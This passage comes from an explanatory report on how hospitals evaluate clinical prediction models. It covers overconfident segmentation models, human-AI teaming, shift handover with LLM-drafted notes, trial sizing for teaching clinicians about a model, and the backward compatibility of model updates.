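People recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk looked at six posts, with the two classifiers' explanations side by side. Each explanation showed at most six words that had influenced the classifier. Participants then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. The researchers tested four combinations of methods for explaining the classifiers and selecting the posts, with 100 people for each. Participants were good at picking the cleaned classifier under all four, and did best when LIME produced the explanations and SP-LIME's selection rule picked the posts.

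The examples therefore revealed a fault that did not show in the accuracy figures, because the 94.0% came from posts with the same misleading words as the training data. This is consistent with the rule that counts should decide, since anyone who had counted errors on the new web pages would have picked the right classifier without seeing an example.

Examples with explanations could similarly protect a hospital whose local data contain such a fault. For instance, a card could show that a sepsis alarm depended mainly on a test the doctor had already ordered.

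The experiment is only weak evidence for this use. The word "Posting" plainly has nothing to do with atheism, but clinicians may find it much harder to spot a misleading pattern in vital signs. The researchers also chose two classifiers with a large, known difference. Every participant saw explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the posts and predictions would have been enough on their own.

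### Models that fail on the same patients

Some candidate models differ more in how certain they appear than in which patients they get wrong. In *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026) compared three types of software that outline liver tumours on CT scans. They trained all three on the same 103 patients and tested them on 133 patients from two outside collections. They scored each outline by its overlap with an expert's, from 0 (none) to 1 (a perfect match).

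On the larger outside collection (118 patients), the convolutional model scored 0.37 on average and the state-space model 0.35. The transformer scored 0.13 to 0.15 lower than the other two. All three failed on largely the same patients, mainly those with small tumours. When a patient had less than 5 millilitres of tumour in total, the models failed completely 61% to 76% of the time. Only 2% of the training patients had so little tumour, compared with 31% of the larger outside collection. Averaging the models' outputs did no better than the best single model.

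The models differed sharply in confidence, the probability they assigned to their own answers. When the convolutional and state-space models failed completely, the highest tumour probability they gave anywhere in the scan averaged between 0.41 and 0.46, compared with 0.98 for the transformer's complete failures. In one patient with a large tumour, the transformer missed the tumour entirely and outlined the spleen instead, with a probability of 0.999.

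A radiologist could use the convolutional model's low confidence as a warning. When Kutlu and colleagues set aside the half of patients whose outlines had the lowest confidence, the convolutional model's average score on the rest rose to 0.63, with no complete failures, while the transformer's rose only to 0.39.

A hospital would probably have rejected the transformer on accuracy alone. The researchers also had to train it with somewhat different settings, so they can't attribute its overconfidence purely to the type of model. But two equally accurate models could also differ in how overconfident they are, and a count of right and wrong answers would not show it. A comparison set should therefore include a few patients on whom both models failed, with each model's confidence printed on the card.

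The seven systems in ClinEdge also tended to fail the same cases. In 11 of the 32 cases, all seven failed, whereas independent failures would have produced about six such cases. On average, two systems gave the same result, pass or fail, on 74.4% of cases, compared with 66.8% if they had failed independently. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most systems chose the same wrong answer. No system expressed doubt about any case it failed.

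Sharma and colleagues chose cases they expected the systems to get wrong, so these figures do not measure everyday performance. Most of the cases were orthopaedic. The researchers may also sell evaluations based on the set. The systems would inevitably fail on some of the same cases, because some cases are harder than others.

Even so, a hospital should not assume that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. If A and B failed independently, they would both be wrong on about 19 of the 1,000 patients, but in the example they are both wrong on 70. B disagrees with A on only 50 of A's 120 errors, and also on 90 patients whom A got right.

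### The most accurate model and the best partner

So far, the comparison has judged each model by its own forecasts, but patients are affected by what the clinician decides after seeing them. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that the most accurate model does not necessarily lead to the best decisions. They imagine a person who either accepts a model's answer or works out her own, which takes time. An error does harm whoever makes it. If she wants the best overall result, she should accept the model's answer when:

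model's confidence ≥ her own accuracy − cost of deciding herself ÷ (1 + cost of an error)

Suppose a doctor is right about 95% of the patients she assesses herself. A correct decision earns 1 point, an error loses 3 points, and each assessment takes time worth 0.2 points. She should follow the model when its confidence is at least 0.95 − 0.2/4, or 90%. Models A and B have the same accuracy as before, but B is highly confident about more patients.

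| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence of 90% or more | 380 right of 400 | 670 right of 700 |
| Lower confidence | 500 right of 600 | 170 right of 300 |
| Model alone | 880 right | 840 right |
| Patients the doctor assesses | 600 | 300 |
| Doctor and model together | 950 right | 955 right |
| Total points | 680 | 760 |

The doctor would score 600 points without a model. With B, she makes about as many correct decisions as with A but does half the work. Most of B's extra errors are on patients she assesses herself, so they do no harm. A's higher accuracy comes from patients it gets right 83% of the time, which is not often enough for her to skip her own assessment.

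Bansal and colleagues tested the idea by training models to maximise the team's expected score instead of their own accuracy. On intensive-care records used to predict deaths, one such model was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a standard model but raised the expected team score from 0.694 to 0.760. However, the expected score is higher when a model is more confident in a correct answer, even if the final decision is the same. When the researchers scored only the decisions, the team's result fell from 0.800 to 0.765, and it fell on all four of their real datasets. The expected gain on the intensive-care records also disappeared when an error was penalised five times as heavily as a correct decision was rewarded, which may be closer to medical practice. The users in these tests were simulated, so the paper shows that a more accurate model can be less useful to the team, but not that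 this happens often.

Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, asked 110 people to judge which colour of dot was most common in a short animation, with an AI's answer and confidence to help them. People made better decisions when the AI's confidence more clearly separated its right answers from its wrong ones. Their theory predicts that a less accurate model can help people more than a more accurate one if its confidence is informative enough, except when people are only guessing. In that case they should always follow the model, so the most accurate model is best for them.

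### Why the best partner is hard to identify

The example with the doctor assumes that she is right about 95% of patients in every group, but the patients a model is unsure about are probably harder for her too. If she were right about 92% of the 600 patients A is unsure about and 85% of the 300 B is unsure about, she would make 932 correct decisions with A and 925 with B. The hospital would need to know her accuracy on the patients each model is unsure about to tell which model leads to more correct decisions.

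In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) propose a way to estimate how much each model would add to clinicians' own judgment. Analysts collect clinicians' unaided decisions, measure how well those decisions predict the outcomes, and then measure how much the prediction improves when they add a model's output. The candidate with the largest improvement is potentially the most useful, at least for a clinician who uses it perfectly.

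The team tried this with 421 people who estimated house prices. Two models had almost the same average error, but one had more to add because it used information that participants could not interpret. It reduced participants' error by 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for the other. The difference was small even though the experiment was designed to produce one, but it grew to 6.9 against 5.3 when the display highlighted what the model could add. The team also compared five models that read chest X-rays. All five added information to radiologists' reports, with only slight differences between them.

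Researchers can predict quite well how people and a model will perform together when they have many people's answers to the same questions. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) reports predictions within about two to three percentage points of the actual accuracy on two sets of labelled photographs. Few hospitals have such records of unaided decisions, and these records become hard to collect once a model is in daily use.

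Average results are also a poor guide to how AI will affect any one clinician. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various findings on chest X-rays, with and without AI. On a scale from 0 to 100, the AI reduced one radiologist's average error by 1.4 points and increased another's by 1.3. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict who would benefit. The effects varied even though all the radiologists had seen example predictions from the model beforehand.

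Unaided skill did not reliably predict the benefit either. Yu and colleagues found a strong relationship when they measured skill and benefit on the same X-rays, but it was no longer statistically significant when they measured each on a different set. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some X-rays will usually do better on them the next time, with or without AI, so using the same X-rays for both measurements makes the weakest radiologists seem to gain the most. A hospital that matched models to individual clinicians could easily make this mistake.

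The accuracy of the AI's predictions was a better guide. Radiologists benefited more when the AI's error was smaller, both overall and for about half of the individual findings. But an accurate model does not guarantee that clinicians will use it well. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, in which people working with AI did better than people alone but, on average, worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They fell furthest short of the AI alone when the AI outperformed people alone.

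A hospital should therefore choose the model with the clearly higher net benefit if there is one, and compare how well clinicians work with each model only when the candidates are close. It could then ask clinicians to judge the same patients, with half the clinicians using A and half using B. Such a trial could quickly show a difference in workload. If clinicians assess 60% of patients themselves with A and 30% with B, about 40 decisions with each model would usually be enough, or somewhat more because each clinician makes several of them. Detecting the difference between 950 and 955 correct decisions per 1,000 would take about 30,000 decisions with each model.

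## Using example summaries at shift handover

At the end of a shift, an intensive-care doctor knows which of the model's alarms she dismissed and why, but the doctor taking over doesn't, and has only a few minutes to learn about each patient. The clinicians suggested that INSIGHTS could help at handover, among other uses, but a hospital has to consider the purpose of handover before adding anything to it.

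### What a handover has to transfer

At handover, staff pass on responsibility for a patient and the information the incoming staff need: how ill the patient is, what has happened, what remains to be done and what could go wrong. Tired staff who rely on memory often leave out important details or get them wrong, so many hospitals use a fixed structure such as SBAR (situation, background, assessment and recommendation) or I-PASS, which has five parts. A handover for the sedated patient with a mean arterial pressure of 72 might go like this.

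| Part of I-PASS | What the doctors say |
|---|---|
| Illness severity | Needs close watching |
| Patient summary | Two days after abdominal surgery, sedated, pressure in the low seventies |
| Action list | Repeat the blood count at 22:00 |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | Could still bleed. If the pressure falls and the drain fills, call the surgeon. |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points and asks questions |

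The main study of I-PASS is *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), which covered 10,740 admissions to children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. Each hospital counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the programme, and counted errors for another six months at the same time of year. The programme included a two-hour workshop, role-play, computer templates and feedback from senior doctors. Nurses searched for errors in patient records and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it had happened before or after the change.

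| Per 100 admissions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Medical errors | 24.5 | 18.8 |
| Preventable harm | 4.7 | 3.3 |
| Harm nobody could have prevented | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Spoken handovers took about as long as before, at 2.5 minutes per patient instead of 2.4.

Every hospital adopted the programme, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the improvement. The small change in unpreventable harm makes it less likely that the patients were healthier in the second period. One hospital had an unusually large fall, from 54.0 errors per 100 admissions to 29.8. Without that hospital, the overall reduction is about 17% instead of 23%. Medication errors, which made up about half of all errors at the start, hardly changed. The hospitals introduced all parts of the programme together, so nobody can tell how much the five-part structure would have achieved without the training.

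Later results are less consistent. Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* that written handovers were still better 18 months after the change, but readmissions and complications did not fall significantly. In *Technological Solutions to Improve Inpatient Handover in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Agha-Mir-Salim, Alberto and colleagues (2025) cite a systematic review in which some studies of standardised handover found no benefit or worse results. The evidence for a structured routine is still much stronger than the evidence for adding a model's output to handover, so a hospital without a routine should probably introduce one first.

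### Highlights, predictions and track records

Only one of the three kinds of information a hospital could add to a handover helps clinicians decide how much to trust a model.

| Addition | Example | Needs a prediction model? | Shows how reliable the model is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift highlights | "Pressure fell from 82 to 66 at 15:10 and recovered within ten minutes" | No | No |
| Current prediction | "12% risk of pressure below 65 in the next fifteen minutes" | Yes | No |
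| Model's record | "One alarm today, false. In similar patients, 330 of 600 alarms were correct." | Yes | Yes |

The clinicians interviewed about INSIGHTS proposed shift highlights, which the same software could select. Highlights may help a doctor get to know a patient quickly, but they cannot calibrate the doctor's trust in a model. *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* describes a similar, earlier system by Hunter and colleagues for neonatal intensive care units, which turned patient records into a written shift report with possible problems and care plans.

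A current prediction is useful at handover only if it covers a long enough period. In the I-PASS study, researchers recorded handover sessions that covered about 11 patients each. At 2.5 minutes per patient, a session lasts about 27 minutes, so a fifteen-minute forecast for the first patient expires before the session ends. The incoming doctor would do better to read the latest forecast from the monitor. A forecast for the next twelve hours would suit handover better.

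The model's record can cover similar patients, the current patient, or both. In McCradden's simulated handovers, clinicians particularly wanted to know how the model had performed in their own unit. The record for one patient contains only a few alarms, but it can be informative if the model's errors cluster in certain patients.

Suppose 30% of alarms in dialysis patients are correct. This could be the average of two equally large groups, one in which 50% of alarms are correct and one in which 10% are. A patient who has had three false alarms probably belongs to the second group, and the chance that the next alarm is correct drops from 30% to about 16%. If the rate were 30% for every dialysis patient, the three false alarms would not change that chance. Analysts can use local data to check which description fits better. Even at 16%, staff have to check the patient.

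A full example summary would take too long at handover. Clinicians spend 14 minutes on the ten cards in the onboarding session, which is longer than they have to hand over five patients. They should study the cards beforehand, so a short note about the model's record is enough to remind them.

### What staff say they need

*Ascertaining Design Requirements for Postoperative Care Transition Interventions* (2021) describes four design workshops at a large American hospital on handover from the operating room to intensive care. The 24 participants were nine intensive-care nurses, ten residents and five fellows (doctors in advanced specialist training). They sorted information by whether it is needed at every handover, depends on the patient or can be left out. They then discussed three patient scenarios with predicted risks of complications such as kidney injury, pneumonia and delirium.

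More than two-thirds of the participants were interested only in risks they could act on. Residents said they could use the predictions to plan care for individual patients, while nurses and fellows thought the predictions would not change what they did. All participants wanted to know the reasons for a high risk and preferred a patient's actual risk to a percentile, though the nurses preferred words to numbers.

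Participants also complained about unnecessary detail. "Why do we care about the dose of fentanyl?" asked one fellow, who had no use for it after the operation. Nurses often heard three accounts of the same patient from three kinds of clinician and wanted a written record to check them against. The hospital already had a handover protocol, with laminated copies at the bedside, but more than half of the participants thought staff were not aware of it. Staff could easily be unaware of a new form too.

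For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*, Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) interviewed three doctors and four nurses, in two groups, from one intensive-care unit in Bristol, United Kingdom. One nurse said that "the changing of clinicians really slows things down", because new staff want to get to know a patient before making a decision. A doctor said that after time away it was hard to work out a long-stay patient's current problem. Information was also spread across several computer systems and paper forms.

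The Bristol clinicians wanted a short summary inside a system they already used, which they could click for more detail. They preferred trends to single readings. They were wary of software that told them what to do, and one doctor worried that a list of three options would stop them from thinking of a fourth. They also stressed what they learn by standing at the end of the bed and looking at the patient, which a summary of the record leaves out.

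Both studies were small, and each took place in a single hospital. The Bristol interviews included no consultants, the most senior doctors, and a few people dominated some of the American discussions. Participants were discussing tools they had not used on patients. Their answers still suggest including a prediction only when it could change someone's next action, which rules out most predictions for stable patients.

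### Handover notes drafted by AI

Language models can already draft the whole handover note. Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues reviewed 53 studies of handover technology published up to January 2024. Most tested simple tools such as electronic checklists, and none reported a successful use of AI in practice. Later that year, three hospitals in Taiwan began using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to draft nursing handover notes.

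*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (2026) describes a system that collects a patient's vital signs, test results, reports and other records, and sends each kind to the model with separate instructions. The nurse then reviews, edits and confirms the draft. Before using the system, nurses spent an average of 3.5 to 4.3 minutes on each patient's note, depending on the hospital and shift. Afterwards they spent 1.2 to 2.5 minutes.

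Nurses edited between 51% and 86% of the drafts, again depending on the hospital, shift and month. These figures don't show whether the nurses corrected dangerous errors or changed a few words, or how many errors they missed. The comparison also relies on only one month of data from before the change. The model now also drafts the recommendations, which nurses used to write in an empty box. A nurse who sees a plausible list of priorities may not think of what is missing from it, much as the Bristol doctor feared.

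Another tool, from the American hospital company HCA, drafts shift summaries for nurses in five pilot hospitals. *How HCA and Google built a nurse-approved AI tool*, a Becker's Hospital Review article that draws on a Google news release, reports that nurses at one hospital rated the tool 86% accurate. A rating like this gives little idea of how much the summaries leave out.

*Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) looked at errors directly. Three emergency physicians assessed notes for 50 patients moving from the emergency department to a ward. Each patient had two notes, one written by a doctor and one by a language model.

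| | AI-written notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (out of 5) | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Safety (out of 5) | 4.06 | 4.50 |
| Rate of incorrect content | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| Ratings in which missing information posed a serious risk | 8.7% | 0% |

The physicians judged none of the errors life-threatening, and the model rarely invented facts. But the physicians had helped prepare the model's training data, so they were not independent judges. The AI-written notes scored higher than the doctors' on automatic measures of similarity to a reference note, probably because the team had written the reference notes in the same way as the model's training examples. A hospital should therefore be wary of a vendor that offers only automatic scores.

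Omissions were common in other studies too. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits. GPT-4 left out relevant information in 47% of summaries, invented information in 42% and made other factual errors in 10%, though reviewers thought most of the errors could do little harm. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries reported missing information more often than invented information. But one summary described a patient's "moderate" heart-valve disease as "severe".

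In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study of 292 patients, the AI-written summaries were less complete than the doctors' but about as correct. Both reviewers trusted 85% of the AI-written summaries and 96% of the doctors'.

The language models in the Taiwanese, New York and GPT-4 studies are several generations old, and current ones may well make fewer errors, but omissions have not disappeared. *OmitEHR* (2026) presents software that compares an AI-written summary of a hospital stay with the patient's record and lists what may be missing. Two clinicians checked the software's ten most likely omissions for each of 25 summaries and agreed on at least one real omission in 24 of the summaries.

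On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 of the ten suggestions and both confirmed 2.8, so the clinicians often disagreed about what a summary should include. When a general language model did the checking instead, the figures were 3.3 and 0.7. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) calls this kind of weakness "omission blindness".

A checker designed for handover could help, but the evidence is preliminary. *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026) describes software that looks for gaps in SBAR notes. One version caught about three-quarters of cases of missing safety information. The tests used only artificial notes, which are probably tidier than those nurses write at the end of a shift.

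When a hospital adopts AI-written notes, its staff have to decide how much to trust a second model. The hospital could use examples here too, showing staff a few drafts beside the corrected notes and pointing out what the model tends to omit. This is a natural extension of an example summary, but it is untested.

### A sample entry

The entry below is for the sedated patient at the 20:00 handover. It belongs in the part of I-PASS that covers situation awareness and contingency plans. The details are invented, and a unit's own clinicians would have to set the limits.

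| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Alarm at 18:45: 62% risk of pressure below 65 by 19:00. Pressure was 72. |
| Outcome so far | Lowest 69, at 18:53. Now 74. No fluid, no drug to raise pressure, sedative infusion unchanged. |
| Team's decision | Overruled. The fall followed an extra dose of sedative at 18:35. Hands warm, drain output steady. |
| Model's record | This patient: one alarm today, false. Patients not on dialysis: 330 of 600 alarms correct. |
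| What would change the plan | Pressure below 68 for five minutes, more blood in the drain, or an alarm with no recent sedative dose: examine for bleeding and call the senior doctor. |

The reason for overruling the alarm is the most important item, because it shows when the decision stops applying. The extra sedative explained the alarm at 18:45 but would not explain one at 23:00. With only "false alarm, ignore" to go on, the night doctor could not tell the two alarms apart. If the day team had given fluid, the outcome should read "treated, so we can't tell whether the alarm was right".

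Software could fill in the prediction, the pressures, the treatments and the model's record, but the doctor has to write the rest. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this division of labour. Participants in the experiment worked on a simulated, non-medical task, stopped partway through and wrote a report for a successor. Software then combined each report with the computer's log of events.

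Combining the log with the human reports preserved more useful information than either did alone. The remaining false statements came mainly from the human reports, but those reports also contained advice about strategy that the log lacked. Bishop and colleagues suggest showing readers which statements the log confirms and which rest only on a person's account. The study covered 13 reports, and nobody took over the task, so it can't show whether a successor would have done better.

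### When trust passes from one shift to the next

A day doctor might say, "Ignore the pressure alarms, they've been wrong all day." The night doctor has not seen those alarms and cannot easily check the claim. If he repeats it to the next team, staff may still be ignoring alarms long after the reason has gone. Over-trust can spread in the same way, for example if the day doctor says the patient must be fine because the model has raised no alarms.

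As a safeguard, the incoming doctor could look at the patient and the pressure graph and form an opinion before hearing what the outgoing team decided. The hospital could also let every decision to overrule the model expire at handover unless the new team renews it. The I-PASS study offers indirect support. Its doctors had to repeat the main points back, but the study tested this only as part of the whole programme. Forming an opinion first does not seem to have been tested directly at handover, and it has a known drawback. Chen's radiologists gave their own answer before they saw the AI's, and usually kept it even when the AI was right.

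### Slow changes that no highlight shows

Shift highlights favour dramatic events, so a slow decline can go unnoticed. Suppose a patient's pressure falls steadily from 85 to 69 over twelve hours, a drop of only a third of a point between fifteen-minute readings. With the settings in the earlier worked example, INSIGHTS gives any part of this decline a trend score of about 0.2, compared with 60.5 for the sudden fall in window C. The sudden-change score is zero, and the range score is only 0.12 even at 69. A few brief dips while nurses turned the patient would easily fill the summary, although the slow fall may matter more.

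AI-written notes can hide slow changes too. The Taiwanese system takes vital signs from the last eight hours, so a decline over two days may look almost flat in every note.

To guard against this, the hospital can print a graph of the whole shift above the highlights, with the patient's usual pressure and the pressure at the same time the day before. The software could also score the change over the full shift as well as over short windows. In the two interview studies, the American clinicians asked for baselines and the Bristol clinicians asked for trends, but neither study tested whether this information helped them notice a decline. The graph should appear even when there are no highlights. A message such as "no highlights does not mean stable" may not be enough, since a similar warning did not protect the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment.

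### Making room for the entry

The sample entry has about 100 words and takes around 40 seconds to read aloud, more than a quarter of the 2.5 minutes available for the patient. Unless the handover gets longer, clinicians have to leave out something else, which could be an allergy or an unchecked test result.

A hospital can limit the entry to cases where staff overruled the alarm or where the alarm still affects the plan. The doctor can also say a shorter version and leave the rest on the screen: "The model raised an alarm at 18:45, just after extra sedative. We overruled it and the pressure held. If it happens again without a dose, look for bleeding." This takes about ten seconds and follows what clinicians asked for in the workshops and in Bristol, but neither group tried it.

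The hospital can check whether the model entry crowds out other information by counting how often handovers include key items, as the I-PASS study did for nine written and five spoken items. If staff mention allergies or unfinished tasks less often after the entry is added, the hospital should shorten or remove it. In the I-PASS study, handovers became more complete without taking longer, but those hospitals were not also adding a model's predictions.

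## Testing example summaries and keeping them current

A randomised trial could test whether a summary calibrates trust, which the INSIGHTS interviews did not do. Researchers would teach clinicians about a model in different ways, then record what the clinicians do with its forecasts for new patients.

### Three kinds of teaching and two models

The trial needs to include a poor model as well as a good one, because a summary that makes clinicians follow both more often promotes the models without helping clinicians judge which to trust. Researchers could take two blood-pressure models that have run silently on the same unit and randomly assign each clinician to learn about one of them in one of three ways.

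| Group | What clinicians study |
|---|---|
| Figures | The share of alarms that were correct and of falls that the model caught, for dialysis patients and for others |
| Examples | Ten example cards without those figures |
| Both | The ten cards and the figures |

Every group should have the same study time, or a longer session could explain the result. The main comparison is between "both" and "figures", because a hospital can print a table of figures at almost no cost and needs to know whether the cards add anything to it.

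Each clinician then judges 40 new patients, before and after seeing the forecast. They get no feedback, so that they don't learn from the test itself. The model is wrong on 12 of the 40, which is more than a good model's usual share, but two or three errors per clinician would show little about over-reliance. Some of the 12 should resemble patients on the cards and some should not, to show whether clinicians apply a lesson to patients it doesn't fit. Someone who did not build the summary should draw the test patients at random from a large pool, so that the result does not depend on 12 odd cases.

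Asking clinicians for a first answer may itself reduce over-reliance. Karraz and Shahin cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people over-relied less when they had to commit to a judgement before seeing an AI's recommendation. A trial that uses this method could find less over-reliance than the same clinicians would show on a ward. Researchers can check this by showing a random half of each group the forecast from the start.

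The 12 errors should include falls in pressure that the model missed. Karraz and Shahin argue that committing first doesn't protect clinicians against these errors, because a monitor that raises no alarm never prompts a decision. The test software should therefore ask the same question about every patient, such as "When would you next check the pressure?" If clinicians choose longer gaps after seeing that the model raised no alarm, they are treating the lack of an alarm as reassurance.

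A second, shorter test two months later would show how much clinicians remember.

### Why stated trust cannot be the main outcome

A summary of a poor model should lower clinicians' trust in the model and may well leave them less satisfied, so if researchers scored the trial by satisfaction or average trust, the best summary would score worst. Ratings can also move in the opposite direction from behaviour. The prostate radiologists reported less trust in the AI after the second session but followed it slightly more often.

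Researchers should ask the clinician how many of the next 100 alarms in dialysis patients she expects to be correct. If she answers 60, but only 30 in 100 past alarms were correct, she over-trusts those alarms by 30 percentage points. Researchers should report this gap for each kind of patient, but as a secondary result, because a clinician can know the right number and still not act on it.

The test should mainly measure over-reliance, but it should also check that clinicians have not simply started ignoring the model. The table shows four possible results for the doctor with 200 decisions. In 40 of them, the doctor's first answer was wrong and the model's was right, and in 20, the doctor's first answer was right and the model's was wrong.

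| | Corrections accepted | Correct answers given up | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figures alone | 70% | 40% | 20 |
| Summary that calibrates trust | 70% | 25% | 23 |
| Summary that only raises trust | 80% | 60% | 20 |
| Summary that only lowers trust | 45% | 25% | 13 |

The second and fourth rows show the same fall in over-reliance, but only the second summary helps patients.

### How many clinicians the trial needs

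Suppose researchers want to detect a fall in over-reliance from 40% to 25%. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of finding this one if it does. Those two choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the standard formula:

decisions per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.40 − 0.25)² ≈ 149

Each group therefore needs about 150 decisions in which the model is wrong. If over-reliance fell only half as far, to 32.5%, each group would need about 640.

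Only decisions in which the clinician was right at first count. A clinician who is right at first on 8 of the 12 patients whom the model gets wrong contributes 8 decisions. Those 8 are not independent, since some people follow models more readily than others. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the number of decisions required by 1 + (decisions per clinician − 1) × the intraclass correlation, a measure of how alike one person's decisions are. With a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, and each group needs about 253 decisions from 32 clinicians. With a correlation of 0.3, each group needs 58 clinicians. Researchers should run a small pilot to estimate the correlation before they fix the trial's size.

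Checking for under-reliance requires more clinicians than testing the main outcome. Suppose clinicians who see figures alone reject 30% of useful corrections, and researchers want to rule out a rise of 10 percentage points or more among those who see both figures and examples. Each group then needs about 330 decisions in which the model is right and the clinician was wrong at first. If each clinician again contributes 8 such decisions and the correlation is 0.1, that means about 70 clinicians per group, or 210 across three groups, with half of each group learning about each model. Researchers would need about 420 to answer the question for each model separately.

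No single unit has that many clinicians, but a trial across several hospitals is realistic. Jabbour's team recruited 259 clinicians from nine states for its experiment on withheld predictions. A unit with 30 clinicians can still run the short test from the onboarding session, but that is too few for a firm answer about whether the summary works.

### Randomising in daily practice

A test on recorded patients can't show what staff do on a busy night. Harris, Bonnici and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical deployment environments*, propose that hospitals evaluate models continuously by randomising their alerts. They report that of about 350,000 studies in the ClinicalTrials.gov registry in 2020, 358 evaluated machine learning for health and only 66 of those were randomised. They also cite NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, where a small team used randomised alerts to complete ten trials in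 one year.

A hospital could introduce its summary to wards in random order and compare how staff respond to alarms on wards that have it and wards that don't yet. Randomising individual clinicians would be less reliable, because colleagues on the same ward may tell each other what the summary says. This design can't measure over-reliance directly, because nobody on a ward records what clinicians thought before they saw the model's output. But the hospital can still check whether staff treat fewer patients after the kinds of alarm that the summary describes as usually false, and whether more patients then come to harm.

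### How a summary goes out of date

Each card describes the model, the patients and the treatment at one moment. Harris and colleagues contrast pacemaker software, which works in a fixed setting, with models that read records from hospitals, where new wards open, staffing changes and a pandemic can cause widespread disruption.

A change in the mix of patients can make the overall figures wrong even if the model performs as before in every subgroup. In the earlier example, 48 of 160 alarms for dialysis patients and 330 of 600 alarms for other patients were correct, or 50% overall. If the hospital opens a second dialysis unit and alarms for dialysis patients triple, the overall share of correct alarms drops to 44%. The lesson about dialysis patients still holds, but the number of patients each card represents is out of date.

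Changes in practice are harder to spot, and the summary can cause them. Suppose staff follow the rule on the pocket card and check the dialysis machine after every alarm. They slow the fluid removal, the pressure holds, and the share of dialysis alarms followed by a pressure drop falls from 30% to 15%, although the model has not changed. An analyst who built a new summary from these records would teach staff that dialysis alarms are nearly always false. Staff might then stop checking the machine, and pressures would start to fall again. Harris and colleagues describe this problem for models in general: when a model changes what clinicians do, the historical patterns behind its predictions become obsolete. Analysts can avoid this mistake only if they have logged the treatment and kept treated patients separate.

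### A better model and worse decisions

What clinicians have learned about a model can stop being true when the model is updated. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who has learned over a year to trust a readmission model on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate instead of 95%, but the new version makes its errors on elderly patients. The doctor doesn't know this and keeps trusting the model for these patients.

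The team tested the idea with crowd workers, who sorted 150 box-like objects into defective and not defective with help from an AI called Marvin. Marvin was right 80% of the time and made its errors on objects with particular features, such as blue squares. For each object, workers could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or pay for a perfect answer and earn nothing on that object. Always accepting would also earn nothing on average (0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0), so workers could earn money only by learning when Marvin was wrong. The researchers assigned the true labels at random so that nobody could learn the task itself.

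Halfway through the experiment, the accuracy of Marvin, the AI, rose from 80% to 85%. Workers earned more when the update introduced no new kinds of error. When it did introduce them, workers did worse than those whose AI had stayed at 80%, because they had to relearn its weaknesses. Their results recovered with practice, but they found out after every object whether they had been right. Clinicians often find out late or never, so they could take much longer to notice that a model's errors have changed.

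The same thing could happen with the blood-pressure model. Suppose staff have learned to follow it for surgical patients and to use their own judgment for the other 600 patients, and they are wrong about 60 of those 600.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrong, 400 surgical patients | 20 | 60 |
| Model wrong, 600 other patients | 100 | 40 |
| Model wrong, all patients | 120 | 100 |
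| Final decisions wrong | 80 | 120 |

The new version of the model makes fewer errors, but the staff make 50% more errors than they did with the old one, because the old version did poorly on patients the staff never left to the model.

Bansal and colleagues define an update's compatibility score as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. If the new version gets 820 of the old version's 880 successes right, it scores 93%. The score gives every new error the same weight, so a hospital should also calculate it for the patients for whom staff should follow the model, according to the hospital's summary. If those are the surgical patients and they account for 45 of the 60 new errors, their score is 88% (335 of 380).

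Updates can be far less compatible than this. When the researchers trained a small neural network to predict deaths in hospital using 5,000 records instead of 200, the area under the curve rose from 0.71 to 0.84, but the new version was wrong on 24% of the patients the old one had got right. With logistic regression, a simpler method, the figure was 60%. Most updates are smaller changes than this. The researchers also found that developers can often improve compatibility with little loss of accuracy by adding a penalty for new errors during training, so a hospital can reasonably ask a vendor to do this.

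### A maintenance routine

Maintenance starts with logging each forecast's probability and time, the model's version, the alarm threshold, any missing measurements and the patient's subgroup. The software should then add what staff did, when they did it and what happened to the pressure. Without the version number, nobody can tell later which version of the model failed.

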